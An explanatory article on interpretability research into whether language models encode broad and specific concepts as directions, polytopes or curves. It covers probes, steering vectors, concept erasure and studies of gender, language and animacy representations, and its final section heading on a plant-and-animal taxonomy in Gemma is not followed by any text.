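# How language models encode broad and specific concepts: directions, hierarchies and curves

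## What it means for a concept to be encoded linearly

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. It passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Much of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) is about how the positions of these points relate to what the text means.

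The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models encode concepts as directions in their representation spaces. For example, shifting an activation along one direction changes the output from English to French, and shifting it along another changes "king" to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Over the same years, researchers kept finding concepts that do not fit on a line and look more like triangles, many-dimensional subspaces or circles. Single directions tend to encode broad concepts, such as the language of a text or whether a noun is animate, while the other shapes tend to encode more specific ones, such as kinds of animal or days of the week. Specificity may explain the difference, but testing this requires first defining "linear", "complex" and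 "specific", because papers use each term in several ways.

### Reading and changing activations

At the top of the stack the model has to turn an activation into a choice of word. For this it holds one fixed vector per token in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector. The inner product of that vector with the final activation (multiply entry by entry, then add up) is the token's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

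P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x) · unemb(y))

Here x is the text so far, emb(x) its final activation and y a candidate next token. The last step is therefore linear by construction. Lee and colleagues point out that the mathematical results that derive concept directions from this formula hold only for the last layer. Even so, papers often cite these results to support claims about middle layers.

Researchers use a probe to look for a concept in a layer's activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze an image-recognition network, took the activations h from one layer, and trained a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict a label from them. They compared the probe, which does not influence the network, to a thermometer. With only two labels, a linear probe reduces to one vector w and a threshold, and it outputs "yes" if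 w · h exceeds the threshold.

Steering changes the model's activations while it runs. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a researcher takes examples that show the concept and examples that do not, computes the difference between the activations they produce, and adds the resulting vector to the model's activations.

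### Four senses of "linear"

A concept is *readable* if a linear probe can recover it from the activations. It is *steerable* if adding a fixed vector to the activations changes it in the output. It is *one-dimensional* if everything the activations carry about it lies along one line, so that a single number per activation captures it. It is *flat* if it takes up several dimensions without bending, as a plane does. Papers have cited each of these properties as evidence for "linear representation", but none of the four guarantees all the others.

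Readability and steerability are the easiest of these properties to confuse. A probe can show that information has reached a layer, but not whether later layers use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. The two properties also differ geometrically. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that probe vectors and steering vectors are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose activations have two entries, and we rescale them all by multiplying the first entry by 10. A steering vector (1, 1) must become (10, 1) to have the same effect as before, while a probe vector (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The two vectors were identical before the change but point in different directions after it. Whether a probe and a steering vector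 share a direction therefore depends on how we choose to measure lengths and angles.

The confusion between one-dimensional and linear features can be traced to a widely cited definition from Anthropic. In the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah concedes that this earlier definition conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Features are linear in this sense if two features present at once add up, and if a more intense feature is a longer version of the same vector. Features with several dimensions can meet both conditions. Olah thinks linearity is the property worth caring about, because most interpretability work could adapt to many-dimensional features with little change, while a failure of addition would reopen basic questions about how to read a network's weights.

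### Seven points on a circle

The days of the week show how much these senses can differ. Suppose the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Tuesday at about 51°. A linear probe can have one vector per day, each pointing at its own day. Monday's vector gives Monday a score of 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, and every other day less. The vector with the highest score always matches the right day, so the probe reads the day of the week perfectly. A yes-or-no probe for Monday alone also works, with a threshold of 0.8.

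The circle of weekdays needs two dimensions. If we record only each day's position along the line through the centre and Monday, Tuesday coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Tilting the line separates these pairs. At the best tilt, about 13°, the days fall in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, which no longer follows the cycle of the week. The closest two days are 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 for neighbours on the circle, so a little noise is enough to confuse them. A single line keeps exactly half of the points' variance at any tilt.

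Steering can push any day towards Monday by adding Monday's vector. But no single vector shifts every day one day later, because the vector from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the one from Thursday to Friday. That shift requires a rotation. The circle of days still lies in a plane, so the concept's representation is flat.

Lee and colleagues list circles for days and months in two real models, so circles are not limited to toy examples. Much of the evidence for directions still holds despite the discovery of circles. As Olah observes, a single property that a researcher fixes in advance ("is it Monday?") does have a direction, which is the ray from the origin through its point on the circle. A probe tests for a property fixed in advance, so it will find a direction whether or not that property lies on a circle.

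### What "more complex" can mean

When a paper reports that a concept has a more complex encoding than a direction, it may have any of several structures in mind.

A polytope is the convex hull of a finite set of points, meaning the points and everything between them. If "mammal", "bird" and "fish" each have a typical activation, those three points are the corners of a triangle. If "reptile" has one outside the plane of that triangle, the four points are the corners of a tetrahedron. Triangles and tetrahedra are simplices, which are polytopes whose corners are affinely independent, so each new corner adds a dimension. A concept may also fill a subspace of many dimensions without its values forming a simple shape. Or its values may lie along a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved line or surface, such as a circle or a spiral.

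These descriptions overlap. The seven days on their circle are also the corners of a heptagon, which is a polytope, and they span a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace. Meaningful points between the days would favour the circle. In Olah's example, if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a continuous curve. If nothing meaningful ever falls between the corners, the polytope is the simpler description. A polytope and a many-dimensional subspace are both flat, so calling them less linear than a direction assumes that "linear" means "one-dimensional".

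Some features can't be recovered by any single linear reading, but become readable once another feature has been subtracted. To find such features, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. The autoencoder finds the dictionary vector with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that vector's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains.

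When dictionary vectors overlap, an activation's inner product with one of them can misstate how much of that vector the activation contains. Suppose the dictionary includes a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 0) is five times a and contains no b, yet its inner product with b is 3. The activation (1.2, 1.6) is two times b, but its inner product with b is only 2. Ranking the two activations by inner product therefore puts the one without b first. Subtracting five times a from the first activation reduces its false reading of b to zero. With only two vectors in a plane, a probe at right angles to a would also fix the error. But these dictionaries hold far more vectors than the space has dimensions, so no probe can be at right angles to every vector except its target. The paper argues that hierarchies produce such features, with parent and child concepts at right angles to each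 other and siblings allowed to overlap.

### Specific, deep and difficult

Here, how broad or specific a concept is depends on its position in a hierarchy of "is a" relations. A robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so "animal" is the broadest of the three concepts and "robin" is the most specific. The more general term in each relation is called a hypernym, as "bird" is of "robin".

How broad a concept is differs from how deep in the network it is encoded and from how difficult it is. Researchers speak of "high-level" features in late layers, but this describes depth in the network. *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) ranks nine yes-or-no data sets by how well three language models answer them, from film-review sentiment (94% correct on average) to a coin-flip reasoning task (59%), and finds that linear probes reach good accuracy at earlier layers on the easier data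 sets. The paper describes this as a difference between simple and complex concepts, which has little to do with whether a concept is broad, like animal, or specific, like robin. One of the easier data sets, on which probes quickly come close to perfect accuracy, consists of true and false statements about cities, and individual cities are very specific concepts. A result about which layer encodes a concept, or how difficult the concept is, is therefore not evidence for or against a claim about how models encode the hierarchy of broad and specific concepts.

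### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that broad concepts are often encoded as directions, and the strong claim is that the more specific a concept is, the less linear its encoding.

(The labels invite confusion with another pair. Lee and colleagues credit the writer Lewis Smith with a strong linear representation hypothesis, on which all features are directions, and a weak one, on which some are. If the strong claim about specificity is true, Smith's strong hypothesis is false.)

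The weak claim is easy to support. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect ambition, envy, democracy and investigation in short texts, and the probe for ambition reached 91% accuracy at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B. These broad concepts are linearly readable, but the team did not test narrower ones, such as kinds of ambition, so the result is not evidence about a trend from broad to narrow concepts. The weak claim is also hard to refute. Lee and colleagues complain that defenders of a hypothesis about "some" features can dismiss any counterexample by replying that it was not one of the features they meant. Defenders of a claim about what is "often" true can give the same reply.

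The strong claim is easier to challenge, and some cases fit it poorly. The Golden Gate Bridge is a very specific concept, yet it is the best-known example of a single steerable feature, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Numbers are a very general concept, yet the survey lists a spiral for them. Neither case settles the matter, because the strong claim describes a tendency, but they suggest that something other than specificity could explain the difference. It may be the number of values a concept has, since the bridge is either present or absent while numbers form a long ordered series.

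Whether a concept appears linear also depends on how it is labeled. In a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece scored between 62% and 75%. With the same model and board, probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent scored 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the exact feature and the data. Testing the strong claim therefore requires comparing broad and specific concepts while holding the model, layer and data fixed.

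### Tests and their blind spots

One test is to train a linear probe and a small neural network on the same activations. If the network does much better, the linear probe is missing information about the concept. If they do equally well, the test shows only that a linear probe can read the concept. On the seven-point circle, for example, the linear probe is already perfect, so the comparison would not reveal the curve.

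A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the check that became standard. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, fixed across all its occurrences, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Random tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

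| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The network's extra tenth of a point is therefore not evidence of a non-linear encoding. The score of 71.2 shows that even a linear probe can memorise a great deal.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are a poor stand-in for natural language because the best way to solve one is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when the probes ran on an untrained model, so the control score reflects the representation as well as the probe. Researchers still use control tasks, with refinements. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations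 at the same position in the text, so that a probe cannot score well by identifying the position.

Probes can sometimes read real labels easily from a network that has learned nothing, and testing with random labels does not always reveal this. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that probes decode certain remainders of a number perfectly from both the raw input digits and an untrained network. In a simulation by Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, 2026), once a random network was about 100 units wide, a probe could read the concept from it as well as from a trained one. They suggest reversing the probe to measure how much of the activations' variance the concept's values can predict. In a wider version of the simulation, the figure was 99% for a trained network, whose activations lay on a flat plane, and roughly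 20% for a random one, whose activations lay on a saddle. They acknowledge that this measure also gives a low score to a concept faithfully encoded along a curve.

Other tests examine how many dimensions the probe needs, for example by reducing its input and measuring the change in accuracy. When Abdelwahab and colleagues reduced the layer 15 activations to their 20 main dimensions, the ambition probe still scored 74%, compared with 91% using all 4,096. Much of the information the probe uses is therefore in a few dimensions, though clearly in more than one of those 20.

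One can also delete the probe's direction and train a new probe on what is left. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) did this for the sound property that decides between "a" and "an". After the deletion, neither a second linear probe nor a neural network did better than chance, which is good evidence that the property is encoded in one dimension. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found the opposite in small networks that track brackets and parity, where a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested.

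A failed deletion is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a new probe can sometimes recover a concept even when it is one-dimensional. In Jiang's example, the network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y). If the first entry is deleted, a new probe can still read y from the second. But the two possible activations, (0, 0) and (1, 1), lie on one line, so the concept is one-dimensional and the deletion failed because the original probe's direction didn't point along that line. On the seven-point circle, information remains even after the best line is deleted. A new probe can still identify four of the seven days correctly, compared with one in seven by guessing.

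Interventions test whether the model uses what a probe finds. Jiang deleted directions one after another until no linear probe beat chance, and then ran the model without them. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced accuracy by under 3%. Probes can also recover information after the model has finished using it. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, followed models through logic problems. Probes still recovered an intermediate answer with over 90% accuracy when a geometric measure of how cleanly the two possible answers separated had fallen almost to its random baseline.

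### More classes, fewer examples

Nearly every comparison of broad and specific concepts is confounded, because lower levels of a hierarchy have more classes and fewer examples in each.

Raw probe accuracy alone can't show whether a broad or a specific concept is encoded more linearly, because guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer classes. Suppose a researcher has 1,200 animal words, which divide at the broad level into 600 birds and 600 mammals, and at the specific level into 40 kinds with 30 words each. Guessing gets 50% on the broad question and 2.5% on the specific one, while the probe scores 80% and 62%. Measured as a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the broad result is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 60%, and the specific result is (62 − 2.5) / (100 − 2.5), or 61%. Other corrections are possible and might not give a near tie. Unequal class sizes distort the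 comparison further. On one of Jiang's data sets, where a few labels dominate, overall accuracy and accuracy averaged over the classes differ by as much as 0.55.

Small classes also make a probe's accuracy hard to measure. With 1,200 words in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training words, even a random one, so only its accuracy on held-out words is informative. If a fifth of the words are held out, each class has six test words, and one mistake changes that class's score by 17 percentage points.

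The number of classes also limits how many dimensions a study can find. The average activations of two classes always lie on a line, while those of 40 classes can span up to 39 dimensions. A study that uses two classes for a broad concept and 40 for a specific one will therefore report a direction for the first and something like a polytope for the second, whether or not the model encodes broad and specific concepts differently.

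A fair comparison would use questions of the same form at both levels, such as "animal or not" and "robin or not", or seven broad categories and seven kinds of bird, with equal numbers of examples. It would also include a control with random labels at each level, matched in the number and size of the classes. Equal numbers of examples matter for the control too, because selectivity changes with sample size. When Hewitt and Liang cut the training data for their part-of-speech probes, accuracy fell more on the random tags than on the real ones.

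## Language, gender and animacy as directions

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the word vectors of a small language model support analogies. For example, the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

Researchers now cite gender, the language of a text and animacy as broad concepts that much larger models encode as directions. Direct evidence supports this for gender and language, though most of it covers only two genders or two languages at a time. The most detailed recent study of animacy did not look for a direction.

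### Pairs of words that differ in one thing

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) draw on the analogies to define a concept as anything about the output that can change on its own. For example, a word can change from English to French and keep its meaning, or from male to female and stay in the same language. They specify a concept with two values by listing pairs of words that differ only in that concept (counterfactual pairs), such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress" for gender.

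The concept has a direction g if the difference unemb(queen) − unemb(king) is a positive multiple of g and the same holds for every other pair. A probe then comes for free. When we compare the probabilities of two words, the denominator of the softmax cancels, which leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = emb(x) · (unemb(queen) − unemb(king)) = α emb(x) · g

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The first equals sign holds for any two words, including "king" and "turnip", because it only restates how the model computes probabilities. The hypothesis is in the second one, which requires all the pairs to share a direction. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, prove that in a simplified model of language, training on next-word prediction pushes the differences to become parallel.

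A gender direction built from word pairs such as "king" and "queen" can differ from the one a trained probe finds. If the French texts in the probe's training data are mostly about men, the probe may use signs of French to predict gender. The difference between the paired words does not depend on that correlation.

A single word pair doesn't determine which concept it stands for. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they also differ in their first letter and are adjacent ranks in a deck of cards. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) raises this ambiguity and adds that some concepts, such as truthfulness, correspond to no particular pair of words. Averaging over many pairs reduces the ambiguity, because pairs such as "actor" and "actress" share the gender difference but not the others. In *The Geometry of Categorical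 and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) later extended the definition to concepts that have no natural opposite, such as "animal".

### Why steering needs a different vector

Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. Gender and English-versus-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not, because no word can be French and Russian at once. A good steering vector for gender should change the gender of the output without changing any concept that is separable from gender.

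The direction g does not generally do this. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of four words:

| Word | Unembedding vector |
|---|---|
| king | (−1.6, −0.8) |
| queen | (0.4, −0.8) |
| roi | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| reine | (1.6, 0.8) |

The step from male to female is (2, 0) in both languages, so g points along (1, 0). The step from English to French is (1.2, 1.6) for both genders. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1.2, which makes the model more likely to switch to French. Adding (1, −0.75) instead raises "queen" over "king" by the same 2 and leaves "roi" over "king" unchanged.

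In a real model, nobody can list all the concepts that a steering vector should leave unchanged. Park and colleagues get around this by assuming that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, we learn almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The steering vector for g is then Cov⁻¹g, where Cov is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how their entries vary together. In the four-word vocabulary, this matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and multiplying (1, 0) by its inverse gives (1, −0.75).

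The same matrix defines what they call the causal inner product:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov⁻¹ b

The causal inner product is computed by whitening the vectors and then taking their ordinary inner product. Under this measure, causally separable concepts are at right angles. In the example, the gender and French directions, both of length 1, have an ordinary inner product of 0.6 but a causal inner product of 0. There is no special reason to prefer the ordinary inner product, because rescaling the unembedding vectors and compensating in the activations leaves every prediction unchanged. But the derivation doesn't determine a single alternative either, because it leaves one free number per dimension. The authors set all of these numbers to 1 and concede that they have no principle for choosing them.

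### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the definition on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. They took 22 concepts from an existing analogy test, including plurals, verb endings and capital cities, and added four pairs of languages and the contrast between common and rare synonyms. Only single tokens have an unembedding vector, so they couldn't use words like "princess", which the model splits into "prin" and "cess". This left 46 word pairs for English and French, 11 for gender and only 4 for pronouns and their possessives.

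For each pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs and measured how far the left-out pair's difference pointed along that average. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the average much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing and part, as in "bus" and "seats", plausibly because a thing has many parts, related to it in many ways, so the pairs do not share a single change. For the other concepts, the result shows only that the differences align better than chance, while the definition requires them to be parallel.

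The directions for most separable concepts were also nearly at right angles. In LLaMA-2 this was largely true under the ordinary inner product as well as the causal one, but in Google's Gemma-2B only the causal inner product gave sensible results. The right angles are weak evidence, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and whitening can add to the effect. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* develops this objection.

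The other tests apply the directions to material that was not used to build them. The French-to-Spanish direction, built from 35 word pairs, separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. This result is almost guaranteed if the word pairs share a direction, because a model that predicts the next word will be Spanish must have an activation that gives Spanish words higher scores.

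The steering experiment used 15 prompts for which the model's most likely next word was "king", and added the gender vector at increasing strength. This raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but left the log-odds of the capitalised "King" over "king" roughly unchanged, as the theory predicts. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word at full strength was "woman", with "queen" second. The vector therefore makes female words in general more likely, and the rest of the sentence affects which one is most likely.

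### What remains of gender after deletion

"Gender" means different things in different experiments. Lee and colleagues point out that Park's team studied words like "king" and "queen", while the gender feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet concerns bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". A direction that captures one might not capture the other. Both also differ from grammatical gender, which makes the word "table" feminine in French.

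Gender also overlaps with properties that are unrelated to it by definition. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) compared the gender associations of the 103,428 most common English concepts in 12 language models with human judgments of how concrete each concept is. In all 12 models, more abstract concepts had more male associations, and the pattern held across semantic domains. Abstractness and gender can vary freely, so they look causally separable. But a concept's abstractness partly predicts its gender association, and the causal inner product assumes that separable concepts have no such dependence. Park's assumption concerns words drawn at random from the vocabulary, so this finding doesn't strictly contradict it, but the overlap is a reason to check a gender vector for side effects.

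Word vectors seem to encode gender in more than one direction, since removing a single gender direction leaves gender information behind. Early attempts to remove bias found a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and subtracted each word's component along it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, showed that the bias survived. Words stereotyped as male still clustered together, as did words stereotyped as female, and a classifier could still tell the two groups apart.

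Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues responded in 2020 with iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear probe for gender and deletes its direction until no such probe does better than chance. This can take more rounds than gender has dimensions, because even a one-dimensional concept can survive the deletion of a probe's direction.

Nora Belrose and colleagues later replaced the repetition with a single calculation, in work on closed-form erasure. A linear probe can learn nothing about a concept if and only if the classes have the same average activation. The best-fitting probe then ignores the activation and gives every word the same probability. For a concept with two values, deleting the line through the two averages is enough. One deletion can therefore prevent every linear probe from detecting gender, provided it removes the right direction for the words in question. This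 is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's result, because their stereotyped words had different averages from the pairs that supplied the deleted direction.

Even perfect linear deletion can leave the concept recoverable. Suppose male words lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and female words at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both averages are at the origin, so the best-fitting linear probe gives all four words the same score, but a rule that compares the absolute values of the two coordinates classifies them all correctly. Ravfogel's team found that a small neural network could still recover gender from word vectors after their procedure. Erasure experiments therefore support the idea that the linearly readable part of gender is encoded as a direction, but they don't show how much of gender is linearly readable.

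### Two languages or eighty-eight

Language looks most like a single direction when a study compares only two languages. In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025) ran translations of the same sentences through two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found the line along which the final activations varied most. Because the translations shared a meaning, they expected this line to separate the languages. For each pair they tested, position along the line identified the language with 96% to 100% accuracy.

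They then used the line to stop a model from mixing languages. When Llama-3.2-1B continued a text that switched from English to Russian halfway through, this lowered an index of language mixing from 0.59 to 0.01. Text that was English throughout scored 0.02. For Spanish, the index fell only to 0.11. Small changes in the steering strength could turn fluent text into endless repetition. For Hindi in the Qwen model, the line of greatest variance seemed to correspond to something other than language.

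Comparing the average activations of two languages can give only one direction of difference. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, had already studied 88 languages in XLM-R, an older model that fills in missing words. For each language, they computed the average activation and the directions in which activations varied most around it. The average and these directions define an affine subspace, with a median of 335 dimensions out of 768. In the middle layers, the subspaces differed mainly in their averages. Once these were subtracted, the subspaces were almost the same, differing by the equivalent of a rotation of less than five degrees and a modest rescaling.

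They tested the offset by adding the difference between two languages' averages to the activations and projecting the result onto the target language's subspace. The share of predicted tokens in the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the original language's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. The initial 10% comes from words that languages share. Each pair of languages therefore has a useful direction, but the differences among all 88 averages can span up to 87 dimensions.

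Linear probes can also identify language easily in more recent models. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese at every layer of six models. Averaged over layers and languages, accuracy ranged from 85.5% to 96.2%, though the paper's introduction gives 99.8%. In five models, a small neural network was at most 0.1 percentage points more accurate on average. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it was 4.5 points more accurate on average and 8.5 points more accurate on Chinese, so the linear probes missed some information about language in that model.

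They also report a jump from near chance to over 90% between the initial vectors and the first layer, which they interpret as an early reorganisation of the space. A simpler explanation is that the probe reads only the last token of each sentence, which is often a full stop. Before the first layer, a full stop has the same vector in English as in French. The first layer's attention to earlier words then lets that vector carry information about the language.

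Reading a language and steering towards it require different vectors. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compared ways of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score combines how often the output is in the right language with how relevant the answer is:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
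| Asking for the language in the prompt | about 67 |
| Direction of a trained linear probe | 48.6 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 |

Linear discriminant analysis also starts from a difference between averages, but multiplies it by the inverse of a covariance matrix to separate the classes as cleanly as possible. This makes the vector better for reading and, if the theory from Park's team extends to middle layers, turns a steering vector into a probing vector. The benchmark's methods also differ in other ways, such as the amount of data behind each vector, so the multiplication may not explain the whole gap. Still, a researcher who had tried only the probe direction might have concluded that language was barely steerable.

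The amount of space that language takes up depends on how many languages a model learns. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) measured this from the differences between translations of the same text. If sᵢ is the strength of these differences along dimension i, the effective number of dimensions is

d = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

The measure d equals k when k dimensions are equally strong and the others contain nothing. It grew considerably with the number of training languages and reached up to half of the available dimensions. Some of this may reflect the wording of individual translations, since d is computed from every difference and not just the averages. Still, a concept as broad as the language of a text doesn't have to be one-dimensional. It can be a single direction in a study of two languages but take up a large subspace when a study includes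 many.

### Animacy from people to objects

Animacy is the distinction between things that are alive or can act on purpose and all other things. English has no ending or particle that marks it, so a model has to infer it from meaning and context. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a set of components and connections in the network, called a circuit, that makes this inference.

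One animacy test uses pairs of sentence openings that differ in one verb. "The victim was examined by the" fits a person, such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" fits a thing, such as a light. Filtering for plausibility and single-token words left 9,532 pairs. For each opening, the test takes the average score the model gives to roughly 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtracts the average for a similar number of nouns for things. A model passes a pair if the difference is positive for the first opening and negative for the second. Guessing would pass 25% of pairs, and GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B passed between 45% and 50%.

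Using only pairs that a model had passed, they ran the model on the opening that calls for a thing while copying the signals on selected connections from the other opening. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that restored at least 85% of the difference in score. Qwen needed 1.74% of its connections, and the other models needed between 7% and 13%. Removing just the 20 most important connections destroyed the effect in all four models.

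The circuits generalized only partly. With the same nouns in sentences from another data set, their accuracy was 95% in GPT-2 and 33% in Qwen. When both the sentences and the nouns changed, the circuits scored between 5% and 52%, while the full models scored between 84% and 94%. The models therefore use other components for animacy in other settings.

Punzo and colleagues do not test whether animacy is a direction. Their measure is close to a single linear reading by design, because the average score for people minus the average score for things is the inner product of the final activation with one fixed vector. That vector can predict the model's preference without capturing everything the model encodes about animacy. Their closest evidence about geometry is a plot of the verbs' earliest activations, where verbs that call for people separate from verbs that call for things along two dimensions.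 They find that this early contrast aligns with the choice of output only after later layers have transformed it, so a direction found at one depth might not work at another.

The animate nouns were also all words for people. Linguists often treat animacy as a scale that runs from humans through imaginary beings, animals and plants to objects. A direction can represent a graded property like this, since words can fall at different points along it. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) built 32 axes in Llama models from pairs of opposites such as "soft" and "hard", and measured where 360 words fell on each. These positions correlated with ratings from 1,750 people on every axis, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to over 0.8.

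Animacy was not among the axes. The nearest candidate in the survey, a scale from human to machine, was dropped because it was too similar to one from natural to artificial. This hints that an axis between people and objects would also pick up differences other than animacy. The remaining axes overlapped a good deal, and steering a word towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it soft.

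Categories can also fall in the correct order along a line without the line capturing the whole concept. Suppose the average activation is (1, 0) for humans, (0, 0) for objects and (0.5, 0.6) for animals. Along the line from objects to humans, objects score 0, animals 0.5 and humans 1. But steering an object's activation halfway towards humans moves it to (0.5, 0), which is closer to both humans and objects than to animals. To test whether one binary direction captures animacy, a study would have to include animals and plants and measure how far they fall from the line between humans and objects.

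### Families of languages and kinds of verb

Languages form a hierarchy (Dutch, for example, is a Germanic language), so they can be used to compare how the same model encodes broad and specific concepts. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product to examine this hierarchy in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B. It finds a direction for the Germanic family and a simplex formed by the individual Germanic languages, roughly at right angles to that direction.

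This is the clearest example of the contrast between broad directions and specific polytopes, but the number of values differs between the two levels. Several language families compared with one another would probably form a simplex too. The right angle is also unsurprising, because most pairs of vectors in so many dimensions are close to perpendicular. The distances between languages within a family are more informative because they reflect how similar the languages are, which neither the number of languages nor the number of dimensions would produce. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) provides similar evidence, since its steering vectors for one language also helped with closely related languages.

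*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) ranks the dimensions that matter most for predicting words in a set of simplified children's stories, and groups words by whether they are positive or negative on each. Words that are positive on both of the first two dimensions are verbs, so even this broad category needs two dimensions. Further dimensions split the groups more finely, for example by tense. With this method, specific categories necessarily take more dimensions than broad ones, because one dimension can only divide words into two groups, while five can divide them into as many as 32.

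Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a similar structure for nouns. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "hunts", has a direction and a threshold, and a bird of prey exceeds both thresholds. If attributes are either present or absent, a single linear probe can still identify such words by adding their readings along the two directions and setting a high threshold for the sum. This can fail when attributes are graded. If both thresholds are zero, a word with readings of 5 and −1 has a higher sum than one with readings of 1 and 1, but only the second word exceeds both thresholds. A specific concept could therefore require several directions even though each of its attributes needs only one.

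The idea that specific concepts are less linear has less support when broad and specific concepts are compared using the same kind of question. All 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2 had two values, and narrow ones, such as the change from "agree" to "agreement", aligned with a direction just as gender did. In *CLaS-Bench*, each language is a specific concept with its own steering vector, and these vectors scored 95 for German and Dutch, 94 for Swedish and 90 for Danish. The same method scored only 16 for Maltese, which is no more specific than Dutch. Lack of knowledge of Maltese does not fully explain the low score, because the model scored 69 when an English prompt asked it to answer in Maltese.

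## A taxonomy of animals and plants in Gemma's output layer

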